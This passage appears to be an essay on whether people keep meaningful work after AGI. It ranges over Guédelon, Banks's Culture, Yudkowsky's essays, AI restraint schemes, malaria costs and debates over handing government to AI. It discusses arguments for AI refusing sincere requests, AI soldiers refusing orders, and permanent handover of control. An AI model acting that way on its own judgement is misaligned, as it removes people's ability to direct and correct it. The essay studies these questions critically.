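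Hammerton likes much of the book but makes two criticisms of this optimism. First, Bostrom says that beauty, pleasure and engaging challenges might make up for any lack of meaning, but he never explains how to weigh these goods against one another, so we can't tell whether they would. Second, Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning allows for meaningful lives in utopia. He doesn't defend that theory against its competitors, and on Metz's theory the lives would fall short. Hammerton grants that Bostrom may not have meant to write a technical book about value.

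The first criticism matters more here. Nobody disputes that the future will contain other good things. Someone deciding whether to regret the end of human science needs to know whether those things are worth what she is giving up, and people with different attachments could reasonably answer differently.

### A castle built the slow way

Most of these examples involve one person or a few. Guédelon, a building site in a forest in Burgundy, is a test of whether a chosen challenge can also be a large shared project. About forty people there are building a thirteenth-century castle with thirteenth-century methods. The founders laid the first stones in 1997 (Michigan Public, 2023), and the castle is still unfinished.

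Guédelon's builders include quarrymen, masons, carpenters, blacksmiths and basket weavers. A former lawyer from Paris was making clay tiles there, according to The Walrus. Guédelon is a company that pays its staff, but on its website it also invites any fit adult to spend four to six days laying stones, mixing mortar or moulding tiles. They pay €10 a day to take part. About 300,000 people visit every year, 50,000 of them schoolchildren, according to CNEWS's *Passionnés, ils construisent un château fort avec des techniques du XIIIe siècle* (2026).

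Much of this fits Suits's definition. The goal is a castle, which can be described without mentioning any rules, and the rules forbid diggers and concrete. Somebody lifts the stone by walking inside a large wooden treadwheel, which can raise about 500 pounds to the masons several storeys up, according to Open Culture's *Behold a 21st-Century Medieval Castle Being Built with Only Tools & Materials* (2022). A modern crane would lift it faster and with less effort.

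But the builders also accept the rules because they want to learn how medieval people managed. In Batiweb's *Guédelon*, a guide says that "le but du jeu", the aim of the game, is to build in order to understand. The treadwheel is part of an experiment to find out how forty people could raise a castle without engines, which the builders couldn't learn by using a modern crane. It would be an unnecessary obstacle if they only wanted a castle.

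Archaeology Magazine's *How to Build a Medieval Castle* (2025) gives several examples of what the builders have learned. The masons began by cutting very regular blocks, which took two days each. Then the site director noticed that a surviving castle of the period had rougher walls, and realised that the minor lord they had invented as their client could not have afforded such careful work. They changed their method and now cut four stones a day, so the project does not require them to work as slowly as possible. The water mill, modelled on excavated fragments, creaked and barely turned at first. The miller let it run until the wood started to snap, to find out where it would fail. The builders would have learned less from a mill that worked the first time.

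Some of this knowledge has been useful elsewhere. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, many people assumed that rebuilding the roof would require dried timber from very old oaks. Carpenters from Guédelon knew that younger, undried oak could work because they had already built a large roof from it. Six of them went to Paris to help, taking sixty axes forged at the castle.

At present, the castle, the skills, and a body of knowledge that nobody else is producing all depend on the people at Guédelon. AGI would probably change the last of these. An AI that understood wood and stone well enough might not need to break a mill to work out how the original had run. Guédelon would then be closer to a pure game, because historians would no longer be waiting for its results. The skills would still exist only in people who had practised them, and visitors might still prefer to watch a person cut stone.

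Even so, Guédelon would remain a common project. Its builders share a plan, their work fits together, and the castle will outlast them. It also avoids the problem with James's army, because it began with two enthusiasts who wanted a castle, not with a government trying to give people something to do. Others turned out to want one too. Its size is a fairer objection, since it has forty builders and Apollo had 400,000 workers. A larger project is possible in principle. People could decide to reach another planet in a ship designed without AI, which would occupy many engineers for as long as enough of them cared about doing it that way.

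Guédelon can't reproduce the urgency of building a hospital or developing a vaccine. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Medieval Castle in the Making* reports that the workers are proud of how long the castle is taking, and that the site director encourages mistakes because people learn from them. They can be patient because nobody needs the castle. Even the "murder hole" planned above the gate, designed for pouring hot pitch on attackers, will never be needed. But if people took thirty years to build a hospital because they enjoyed the work, patients would go without beds in the meantime. Researchers who refused a faster way to a vaccine would let sick people suffer to preserve their own sense of purpose. Guédelon itself departs from medieval practice when somebody could get hurt, requiring anyone who comes to help with the building to wear safety shoes.

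## Could a capable AI leave people a real part?

An AI that cared about people's sense of purpose might hold back and leave them some of the work, even when people are waiting for the results, as they are for a vaccine. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a civilisation that has to decide how much its machines should leave to people.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks set much of his science fiction in the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people scattered through the galaxy. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, explains that superintelligent machines called Minds govern the worlds where its citizens live. Nobody there goes hungry or uses money. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mentions one of the novels and calls the Culture's values a winning strategy.

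In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks says that human labour in his fictional Culture has become hard to tell from play or a hobby. He thought people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, so a stable society must let them feel they contribute something. Some of the Culture's factories and repairs need intelligent supervision, and the society can adjust the amount needed to suit the number of people who want to supervise. An organisation called Contact helps less advanced civilisations, sometimes by meddling in their affairs, and its good works let the people at home feel "vicariously useful".

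Neither supervising the AI nor taking pride in Contact gives people much of a part. A supervisor whose post exists only because somebody wanted a post is like a foreman whose corrections never improve the cathedral. A citizen who takes pride in Contact without working for it identifies with it as a fan does with a team. Banks recognized this in an interview that Roberts (2014) published, saying that people in the Culture make art for enjoyment, not to prove their brilliance, because they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

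In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the Minds are the Culture's main problem. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he musters the army and beats her himself, so the children are "just along for the ride". The people of the Culture are likewise no longer the main characters in their own story. The Minds don't need them, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Yudkowsky doesn't think it helps to give people small roles that any Mind could instantly perform better. He also thinks good works are a poor foundation for a civilisation, because people who lived only to end suffering would have nothing to live for once they had ended it.

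A reader commenting on the essay objected that, in the novels, a handful of people at any one time can always make the right decision, and the Minds respect them for it. Those few do seem to have a real part, but the other thirty trillion people don't.

Yudkowsky's complaint about main characters combines two things that might bother people, having superiors and having nothing to contribute. He proposes that the first superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, partly to avoid creating a new kind of being that would overshadow the people already here. An unconscious machine wouldn't be a character in the story, but a physicist loses just as much when it answers her question as when a conscious one does.

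### A million dollars, two ways

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky asks how a far more capable being could help people without making their own efforts pointless. He warns that the help may be so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or that people may trust it so completely that they stop trying, as the children of very rich parents sometimes do.

To illustrate the danger of help that is too strong, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that ensures you end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 yourself, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to the total, even though you appear to have earned nearly all of it, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. He compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn whatever you can on top. The flat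 gift is far more generous, yet it interferes less with your life, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

If you earn *e* and the AI guarantees a floor of *F*, the top-up leaves you with max(*e*, *F*), while the flat gift leaves you with *F* + *e*. With the top-up, your work doesn't change your income until you earn more than *F*, and after that each dollar you earn adds a dollar. How much your work matters therefore depends heavily on the height of the floor. If the AI guaranteed only $10,000, most people's income would still depend on their own work.

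Yudkowsky worries that this makes people's freedom depend on exactly how the AI reaches its decisions. A commenter suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had put in more or less effort. The same test works for large projects. A cure, for example, really depends on people if the AI would not supply it after they stopped looking.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the AI should keep people trying by falsely saying it would never rescue anyone, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He suggests instead that the AI could give people a world that runs on better rules and then not intervene. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, he says, because people know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build planes that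 fly. Another commenter objected that the rules we would want may be too complicated for this. A rule that nobody dies of malaria could hardly work like gravity, since something would have to recognise the disease and treat it.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for cancer, saying that if he were trying to cure it, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. His proposal therefore protects people's control over their own lives but not their part in urgent large projects. To keep that part, people would need an AI that held back from such projects, or no AI capable of doing them. Any such arrangement raises four questions: whether the result really depends on people, whether they know the terms, whether they can refuse them, and who is worse off as a result.

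### An AI that teaches but does not do

Suppose an AI will explain any method and criticise any attempt, but will not do the research itself. It can teach a particle physicist the mathematics she lacks, but she has to use it herself. If she gives up, the AI will not finish her work, so the answer to her research question depends on her or another person.

Good teachers usually know the answers, which is a problem if the AI is teaching a researcher. If it already knows what she is trying to find out, her work is like a school experiment, however hard it is. If it has deliberately not worked out the answer, it can't warn her about dead ends without some idea of where they lead. The most honest version would teach only what people had already discovered. It would be an excellent tutor, but people would have to do without most of what it could do beyond tutoring.

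AI companies don't ask for restraint of this kind today. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should respect people's choices and "support their empowerment by default". It accepts that someone may want working code without wanting to learn to program. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, list "undermining human autonomy" among the uses the company will not allow. In one of their examples, a developer has set up the model as a maths tutor, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. The student can't override the developer's instructions, but she can ask another AI.

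These guidelines are mainly about the people who use the models. If a health minister asks an AI for a malaria cure and gets one, the AI has empowered her, but the researchers who would have found the cure weren't part of the conversation. An AI could respect the wishes of everyone who used it and still leave people nothing to contribute. To prevent that, it would have to refuse sincere, well-considered requests, and in the malaria case refusing would harm patients.

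### Fields kept for people

An AI could cure diseases but leave particle physics, history or the exploration of Mars to people. Results in those fields would then depend on people, and everyone could know that the AI was staying out. Slower results would do little harm if people chose the fields well. Nobody would die because physicists took longer to find a new particle, and Klainerman's short proof of the stability of black holes could wait fifty years without hurting anyone.

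But fields of research are hard to keep apart. Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electricity in glass tubes when he discovered X-rays, and doctors were soon using them to look at broken bones. If AI stayed out of physics, some benefits to medicine would come later, and nobody could predict which ones.

The boundary would also be hard to enforce. A teenager who got an AI to explain dark matter and posted the explanation online would spoil the search for everybody, whereas a chess player who consults a computer spoils only his own game. So every AI would have to refuse, including those belonging to people who thought the rule was silly. People outside the field couldn't opt out either. Someone who loves physics and can't do it, but wants to know what the universe is made of, might die without finding out. That is a much smaller harm than dying of malaria, but she would bear it for the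 sake of somebody else's career.

Yudkowsky's readers also discussed whether people would have fields of their own even if nobody reserved any for them. One reader thought comparative advantage would give people some, even if Minds did everything better. Another replied with an example in which people and machines need the same resources. One unit of resources supports either a human, who can make one widget or one gadget, or a Mind, which can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets. Two Minds can then make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Comparative advantage protects people's work only as long as nobody can give machines the resources people live on.

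### Stepping in only for disasters

An AI could also leave the work to people and intervene only to prevent a disaster. Suppose human engineers design a bridge, and the AI will stop them only if the bridge would collapse. Something would still be at stake in the engineers' work, even with the AI ready to prevent a serious failure. Whether the bridge was late, ugly or twice as expensive as planned would depend on them.

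Engineers would still lose something important. If they know the AI would stop a dangerous bridge, they know theirs is safe when it doesn't stop them. The AI has in effect checked the bridge, and their own safety calculations add no more than the duplicators' records added to the insect survey. Keeping people alive is a large part of what makes an engineer's job serious. Surgeons would lose even more, because nearly all their serious mistakes are disasters for somebody. An AI that prevented all of those disasters would leave surgeons little to do that mattered to the patient.

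An achievement under this arrangement can still be real, even though someone stands ready to prevent a disaster. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle lets her wobble and graze her knees, and he would grab her before she rode into traffic, but she is still the one riding.

But the father holds back so that his daughter can learn to ride without him, whereas people after AGI might need a guardian all their lives. He also can't foresee every fall. Yudkowsky notes that human parents may be smarter than their children but can't predict or control their lives in detail. A superintelligence might predict each fall and choose which ones to allow, and an adult who learned that an AI had approved her failures in advance could reasonably resent it. People would find it easier to live with a published rule about when the AI will step in than with its private judgement about each case.

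People might want some risks without any rescue, like those facing Alexander's climber in the crevasse. An AI that heard her shouting and did nothing would be monstrous, whatever she had signed. But people could keep the danger real without anyone ignoring her, by keeping the machines so far away that help took a day to arrive, as it does on some mountains now. Most of any harm would fall on her, and unlike a child with malaria, she would have chosen the risk, because she would know about the delay before she set out and could stay at home.

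If an AI left malaria to human researchers, the need for their work would be real, even though the AI had arranged for them to do it. A government that invents a task for its young people, by contrast, has to create the need. If everyone knows the terms, nobody is deceived, though the arrangement may still feel hollow, as James's army would after machines had taken over its work. The real need makes the researchers' work worth doing, but it also means that other people suffer while they do it. An invented project would spare those people but would matter less. The best candidates for restraint are projects whose results people want but can wait for, such as exploring Mars or understanding black holes.

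### People who keep up

Yudkowsky would like people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them, and then decide what sort of galaxy to make. He finds it odd that the people of the Culture don't do this. They are born significantly cleverer than we are but don't seem to get any smarter with age, and he suspects this is connected to their choosing to die after about four hundred years.

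If the physicist could think as well as any AI, she could contribute to physics without an AI having to leave work for her. She would be only as replaceable as scientists are now. But this works only if there aren't also billions of equally capable AIs doing physics for less. Yudkowsky would therefore hold off on creating new Minds while people grew, so even this arrangement depends on restraint.

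A commenter also pointed out that out of six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately, and whoever gets there first could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. A limit on how fast people could improve themselves would prevent this, but the commenter thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for anyone that smart. Someone who refused to change would have to watch her former colleagues do physics she couldn't follow. Those who did change might no longer care about particles.

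Enhancing researchers' minds would do little to keep people in the search for a malaria cure, because an AI could probably cure malaria long before it could safely enhance anyone that much. Either patients would have to wait for the researchers to catch up, or the AI would find the cure without the researchers.

### Tools instead of AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rather not build AGI, at least for a while. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes a ban on systems that are all three of highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. Systems with only one of these features would be the least worrying, and those with two would need great care. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AGI. To do better nuclear physics, he says, we don't need an AI to be a nuclear physicist, because we already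 have nuclear physicists.

This is the most convincing answer to the worry about rescue. No AI would be standing by with the cure, so if people failed, patients would go without it. Nobody would have to arrange for people to be needed. (Aguirre's main reason for the ban is that he thinks AGI would be uncontrollable, not that people need something to do.)

However, Aguirre's proposal protects people's part in science as a whole better than any one scientist's. One of his examples of the least problematic kind of AI is AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Yet losing to AlphaGo was devastating for Lee Sedol, and a narrow program that only proved theorems could be as hard on a mathematician. Aguirre expects AI to displace a great many workers even without AGI. But in that case, if a tool took over a scientist's question, she could move on to one that no tool could handle,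 which she couldn't do with AGI. People would also still have to decide how the pieces of research fit together.

Nobody could opt out of such a ban, even though everyone could know its terms. It would require limits on computing power, and people who wanted AGI to work on their illness would have to do without. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He still argues for waiting until AGI is safe, because AGI could destroy us if we rush, and almost everyone will still get the benefits if we wait. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime. If AGI is as dangerous as he thinks, they may have no better option, since a catastrophe would kill them too. But if AGI is safe, he loses his strongest argument for making them wait.

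### Would people still know how?

All of these arrangements need people who can do the work, and there is some evidence that people get worse at a task after AI has helped them with it. The best-known case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate lowers patients' risk of later developing bowel cancer and dying of it. Some clinics now use AI to help doctors spot growths during the examination.

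In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after it became part of their routine. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. If using AI caused the drop, then in about 60 of every thousand patients examined without it, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

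AI may not have been the cause, because nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use it and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The review's search found no other study that directly measured a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a later trial, also says there is little evidence on whether doctors improve or get worse over time.

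Beginners may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better when they later worked independently, although the study included only six doctors. Go professionals, who study with programs but play without them, have also improved. Perhaps AI builds people's skill when it trains them but erodes it when it does part of their job. The evidence is far too thin to be sure, but if that is right, it is a reason to prefer AI that teaches people over AI that does the work for them.

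Having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills could harm patients. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, doctors in many randomised trials found more adenomas with AI than without it, especially very small ones. Nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths, and some studies of everyday practice have found less benefit than the trials did. But if the AI does help, a clinic that switched it off one day a week would miss more growths in that day's patients. The clinic should at least tell those patients that the AI is off.

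### What a slower cure would cost

Malaria is the clearest example of the harm in leaving urgent work to people. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 610,000 deaths in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. Most of those who died were children, and most of the deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africanews' *Malaria deaths cases surged in 2024 with gains at stake* (2025).

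Suppose an AI working alone would find a complete cure in one year, and people working without it would need six. If the cure took equally long to reach patients either way, and yearly deaths stayed at the 2024 level, leaving the work to people would cost

5 years × 610,000 deaths a year = 3,050,000 deaths.

If deaths were falling by 5% a year anyway, the figure would be about 2.6 million. If ten thousand researchers took part in the six-year search, the higher figure would mean about 305 deaths for each of them. Shortening the delay helps less than one might hope, because even a single day would mean about 1,670 deaths.

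No reasonable person would accept those deaths to give ten thousand scientists a more meaningful career, and few malaria researchers would want them to. Most of the people who died would have gained no meaning from the decision. They would have had no say in it, and many would have been too young to understand it.

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer trained in biology, would object that a few researchers' careers are the wrong thing to weigh against the deaths. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that AI companies have settled on curing cancer as the one benefit that could make up for everything else, and that this misunderstands what people fear. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about AI taking jobs, the most common fear in every state, and polling in which Americans overwhelmingly wanted the response to AI to be well-paid jobs, not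 income support. She thinks people fear losing their agency, status and place in society, none of which a cure would restore. She adds that society knows how to talk about the value of health but has become much less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose.

This is a plausible account of what people fear, though the polls can't show how much of the fear is about money. Someone may prefer a well-paid job to a government cheque because she thinks the cheque will be smaller or a later government will cut it. Wanting a job is also different from wanting a part in humanity's large projects.

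Teslo goes further and says that curing disease is "fundamentally not worth it" if it comes with a permanent "deprecation of most humans' existence". This could be right even though three million malaria deaths are a terrible loss. A loss of agency could affect billions of people in every later generation, and if it made their lives much worse, the total harm might be greater. But cancer, heart disease and every other illness would each have a delay of its own, and the deaths would add up.

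Her essay opens with a line from General John Stark, "Death is not the worst of all evils." Stark had risked his own life in the American Revolution. A person may decide she would rather die than live without agency, but it is much harder to justify making that decision for a sick child, who might have grown up to disagree. By dying, the child would also lose all the agency she would have had.

Teslo says she isn't trying to settle whether people have to choose between cures and agency, and with malaria alone they don't. An AI that cured malaria and did nothing else would end the careers of some malaria researchers, let millions of people live and have agency, and leave almost everyone else's agency as it was. The harm she fears would come from AI taking over nearly everything. People could let AI cure malaria and still keep particle physics for themselves, since nobody would die waiting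 for its results. Malaria researchers would be right to feel that they had lost something physicists had kept.

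## Is it enough that people choose the goals?

Somebody would have to decide that AI should work on malaria and stay out of particle physics. This suggests a common compromise, in which people choose the goals and AI does the work. For example, people would choose to end a disease or visit Saturn, and AI would do the laboratory work or design the engines.

### What choosing adds

The town that commissioned its cathedral made one choice and then had nothing to do, but choosing can involve much more. A film director may never act, hold a camera or sew a costume, but she still takes part in making her film. She makes thousands of choices, sees what comes of each, and changes her mind. Directing can be an achievement by Bradford's standard, because it is difficult and takes competence.

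The film depends on the director and she is responsible for it, and neither is true of her audience. If the film is cruel, people can fairly blame her, but nobody blames the audience.

A capable AI could take away much of this while doing exactly as she asked. Suppose it offers her three finished films, each better than anything she had in mind, and she picks one. Her choice settles which film people will see, but the AI did the imagining. Now suppose the AI learns to predict her pick and makes only that film. The film still depends on her tastes, but no longer on anything she does. So how large a part someone plays by choosing depends on who thinks of the options, how often she chooses, and whether she understands the options well enough to choose well.

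Even frequent, substantive choices would not satisfy everyone. The particle physicist could join a committee that tells an AI which questions to study first, and she would probably be good at it. She would be like a scientist who gives up research to run a funding agency. Some scientists enjoy that work, but others feel they have left science.

Most people would not sit on the committee. At best they would have a vote. Suppose five billion other people vote on whether AI should build a colony on Mars. You expect a close result, with the share in favour anywhere between 45% and 55% and no value likelier than another. The number of yes votes could then be any of about 500 million numbers, and your vote decides the matter only if that number produces an exact tie. Your chance of deciding is therefore about

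1 / (0.10 × 5,000,000,000) = 1 in 500 million.

In a town with 5,000 other voters, the same reasoning gives about 1 in 500.

A voter could give the same answer as the seamstress. She sewed seams in the spacesuit, even though somebody else would have sewn them if she had stayed at home, and his vote was among those that sent the colony to Mars. But she worked on the seams for months, using a skill she had learned, beside people who knew her, while he took a minute to mark a ballot. If voting feels like watching, that may be as much because a voter does so little as because one vote rarely decides anything.

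Voting isn't the only way to take part in a political decision. A woman who campaigns for a Mars colony for ten years also takes part, and this is close to what Arendt meant by action. She has a better chance of being heard when a town is deciding than when the whole planet is. People who want a part in choosing would therefore do well to keep many decisions local, although no town can decide whether humanity goes to Mars.

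### Who directs AI research?

AI companies already describe their own research as a version of this compromise. OpenAI announced in its September post, *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, people also had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

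In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure relies partly on Claude's judgement of itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports, from Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The two figures are compatible because Claude can write nearly all the code for a project that somebody else designed.

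All of these claims come from the companies themselves, which benefit from telling investors that research is speeding up and telling regulators that people are in charge of it.

OpenAI's statement is about who picks the goals. Anthropic's percentage is about who runs the work, so Claude could lead a quarter of the company's research even if people had chosen every project. We can't tell from either claim whether people choose well, or whether they choose much at all. They may be picking priorities from a list that an AI drew up. It would be more informative to know how often researchers reject an AI's proposals, and whether the research goes better when they do. If it doesn't, their corrections, like those of the cathedral foremen, don't improve the work.

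It also matters which people choose the goals. A small number of OpenAI's staff set its priorities. A bus driver has no part in choosing the next experiment, whether a researcher in San Francisco or an AI picks it, though he may still prefer that a human does.

### Government as a service

The compromise assumes that people should keep choosing the goals. Scott Alexander questions this in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects what he calls true successionism, the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or tramples on their interests, but he finds "handoverism" plausible. Handoverists put human interests first but think AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well.

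Alexander starts from the liberal idea that the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals. He treats it as a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution. He expects that if robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, we will eventually let them, and he sees no reason why legislators should be different. He describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

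Kemalist AI is meant to prevent tyranny. Alexander argues that officials who would like to be dictators can't seize power today because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight, and most workers and soldiers believe in democracy. Powerful AI could replace both. If AI soldiers took orders from the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If three officials had to agree on every order, they could stage one together. Alexander thinks it would be safer to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy, so that they would refuse orders to carry out a coup.

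But then AI would have the final word on who governs, because anyone who guards democracy has to decide what threatens it. The name presumably alludes to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic and removed several elected governments. Alexander replies that people have already given this power to human soldiers, and that giving it to AI would be "just more final". But the finality is a large part of the problem, because human soldiers retire and their successors may see things differently.

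In the second arrangement, an imaginary Claude 10 runs for president against human politicians. It is cleverer than they are, can't lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with you more than they do. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it, assuming it isn't secretly evil. In the third, each citizen trains an AI on her political views. The AI votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and she can overrule it whenever she likes.

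Anyone who would let AI cure malaria should take this argument seriously, because bad government kills people too. Alexander asks his readers to mourn the lives that better politicians would have saved. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let children die so that scientists can keep their vocation has to explain why people should die in avoidable wars so that voters can keep their role in government.

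One explanation is that people agree about what it means to cure malaria but disagree about what government is for. They differ over how much freedom to give up for safety, or how much they owe to the poor. Part of governing is settling such questions among people who will go on disagreeing, and a service provider can't do that just by being efficient. Even if robots collected the rubbish perfectly, a town would still have to decide where to put the dump, and the people who live nearby would want to take part in the decision.

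The Parliament of Angels is meant to respect these disagreements by giving each person an AI that represents their opinions. But the citizen would be like the director whose AI guesses her taste. The laws would depend on her opinions and hardly at all on her actions. People also change their minds by arguing, and the AI would do her arguing for her. Her right to overrule the AI is valuable, but she may seldom know enough about a complicated bill to use that right.

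### Why self-determination might matter anyway

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that the view Alexander defends is common in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks earlier. A man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. She thinks Alexander favours the last of his five arrangements, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully on their side, then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

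Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented to its rule. She also finds no satisfying explanation of how people would stay useful to one another. A few weeks of conversations are weak evidence of how common the view is. She grants that people who build a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society.

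Her question about consent would remain even if the AI were perfectly good. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a general reason for this in a 25 November post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies, word for word, to government by AI.

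This reply holds even if everything Alexander asks his readers to suppose is true. A woman's life is still hers to run, even if her clever sister would run it better. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes the same point about citizens in an essay on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He doesn't lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a machine with better judgement should change that.

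But people might choose a handover. Claude 10 could win a fair election, and self-determination seems to include the right to vote for it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom doesn't extend to selling himself into slavery, because the sale would end his freedom to choose. The same objection applies to giving Claude 10 power permanently, though not to electing it for four years. A permanent grant would also bind people not yet born at the time of the vote. Self-determination is therefore a much better argument against an irreversible handover than against a temporary one.

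Amodei's "never" also sounds too strong. Democracies let judges overrule majorities and central banks set interest rates, partly because experts and independent officials do these things better. One reason most people accept this is that legislatures can change the arrangement.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* uses Amodei's own principle against him, arguing that nobody voted to build AGI and that companies ask people how they would adjust AI, not whether it should exist. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. Amodei said in a February interview that representative governments might have input into the constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is "so slow". This looks like putting efficiency ahead of legitimacy. In September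 he told CBS that democratic governments might jointly oversee AI, and that this would take years to arrange.

### The quarrel of November 2026

For weeks before Amodei wrote his post, his competitors had been speaking out against handing control to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in early November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). On 18 November he told the *New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or by design (summarized in EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

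On 25 November the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic held the view these executives were attacking. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources said that some employees associated with Amodei agreed that people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Axios also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic disputed the account. A spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine it.

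Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the report confused governing the world with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His views on automating such tasks are mixed, and he would consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision. He thinks people will sometimes want to do things themselves, to stay engaged in what matters to them, even if AI does those things better.

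The Straits Times points out that he did not address some of his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction well enough if he meant tasks such as driving. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, which fits it less well. But predicting this doesn't mean he endorsed it, and the evidence about his employees is ambiguous in the same way. Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people who hold it don't always think it is good. We can't tell from an old slide and some unnamed sources how many people at Anthropic want a handover and how many merely expect one.

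Nearly everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their first-day price on the day of the report, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's second story. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, and a promise to keep people in control is good advertising. According to Yeni Şafak, their executives also worried privately that talk of ceding control would provoke political opposition. Ball works for OpenAI, though he writes that his views are his own. Alexander and Teslo don't sell AI, but a quarrel attracts readers to their newsletters, which have paying subscribers.

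Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation seems fair, since all of these companies are building models that can do longer tasks with less help. Amodei's critics can fairly apply the same test to Anthropic. In September Altman had agreed with him that the industry should slow down, but The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release more advanced models.

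### Losing the choice without deciding to

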